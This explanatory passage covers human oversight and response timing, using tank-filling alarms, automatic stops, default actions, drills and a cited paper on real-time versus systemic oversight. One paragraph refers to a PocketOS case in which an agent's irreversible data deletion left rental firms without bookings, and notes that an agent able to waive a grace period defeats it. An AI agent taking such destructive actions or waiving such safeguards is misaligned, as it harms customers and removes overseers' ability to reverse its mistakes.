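Returning to the slower pump gives the operator more time before harm occurs, but it also makes every fill take longer. A pump that slows down only when the level reaches the alarm mark avoids most of that extra time. At a quarter of its speed, it takes 120 seconds to fill the last 60 cm, which leaves the operator 105 seconds after the equipment's delay. A false alarm does little damage, since the tank only fills more slowly until someone checks it. The calculation assumes that the pump slows as soon as the level reaches the mark. If the slowdown waits for the same delayed signal as the alarm, the operator gains less time.

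Airports can similarly slow traffic by leaving more space between arrivals. Washington's approach controllers had agreed to leave four miles between aircraft, but the tower received less than that about 40% of the time. In 2023 they asked for a lower arrival rate. The FAA denied the request, although the NTSB thinks the change could have been an important safety improvement. Wider spacing also means that fewer aircraft can land each hour.

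### Acting without an answer

If an automatic stop on the fast tank has the same 15-second delay as the alarm and valve, it has to trigger at least 30 cm before the tank overflows. If the owner adds a stop at that point and moves the alarm to 150 cm, the tank overflows only when the operator is late and the stop fails. If the stop fails one time in ten, independently of the operator, the failure rate falls from 8% to 0.8%. That independence requires a separate sensor, and false stops would sometimes interrupt filling. An automatic system can safely switch off a pump, but on a jet approaching to land it would have to perform a manoeuvre, because the jet has to keep flying.

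When an operator doesn't answer an alarm, the system's best default action depends on which mistake would be worse. If 9% of unanswered alarms are real, stopping by default is better when the harm would be more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Sometimes it is safer to keep running, as with a pump that cools a reactor. The default action also has to begin early enough to finish before the harm occurs, which shortens the time the operator has to answer.

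A *grace period* delays the permanent effect of an irreversible act so that someone can still cancel it. At PocketOS, a 48-hour grace period would have kept the data recoverable from Friday until Sunday, and the rental firms were already missing their bookings on Saturday morning. However, the provider has to store the data for longer, and a customer who needs it deleted immediately for privacy reasons has to wait. A grace period gives little protection if the agent can waive it, or if nobody would notice the loss in time. A message to the owner when the period begins would make it more likely that someone notices in time.

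### Timing the whole stop

Drills do little for the fast tank at its current alarm setting, because the operator has only 15 seconds to respond. They help much more if the alarm is set at 150 cm. Cutting the median response time from 30 seconds to 20 then reduces the failure rate from 8% to 1.4%.

A drill should use the actual equipment and run from the alarm until the process has stopped. A test in a running helicopter, with helmets on, would have shown that the crew could not hear the tablet's alert. A drill that includes the radio could show how the crew and controller cope when someone talks over an instruction. The NTSB recommended technology that alerts controllers or crews when this happens.

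*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts or corrects a system as it runs, from systemic oversight, in which people change the system or the organisation to prevent future harm. If trained operators keep finishing the drill too late, the people responsible for systemic oversight need to lengthen the response window or add an automatic stop.
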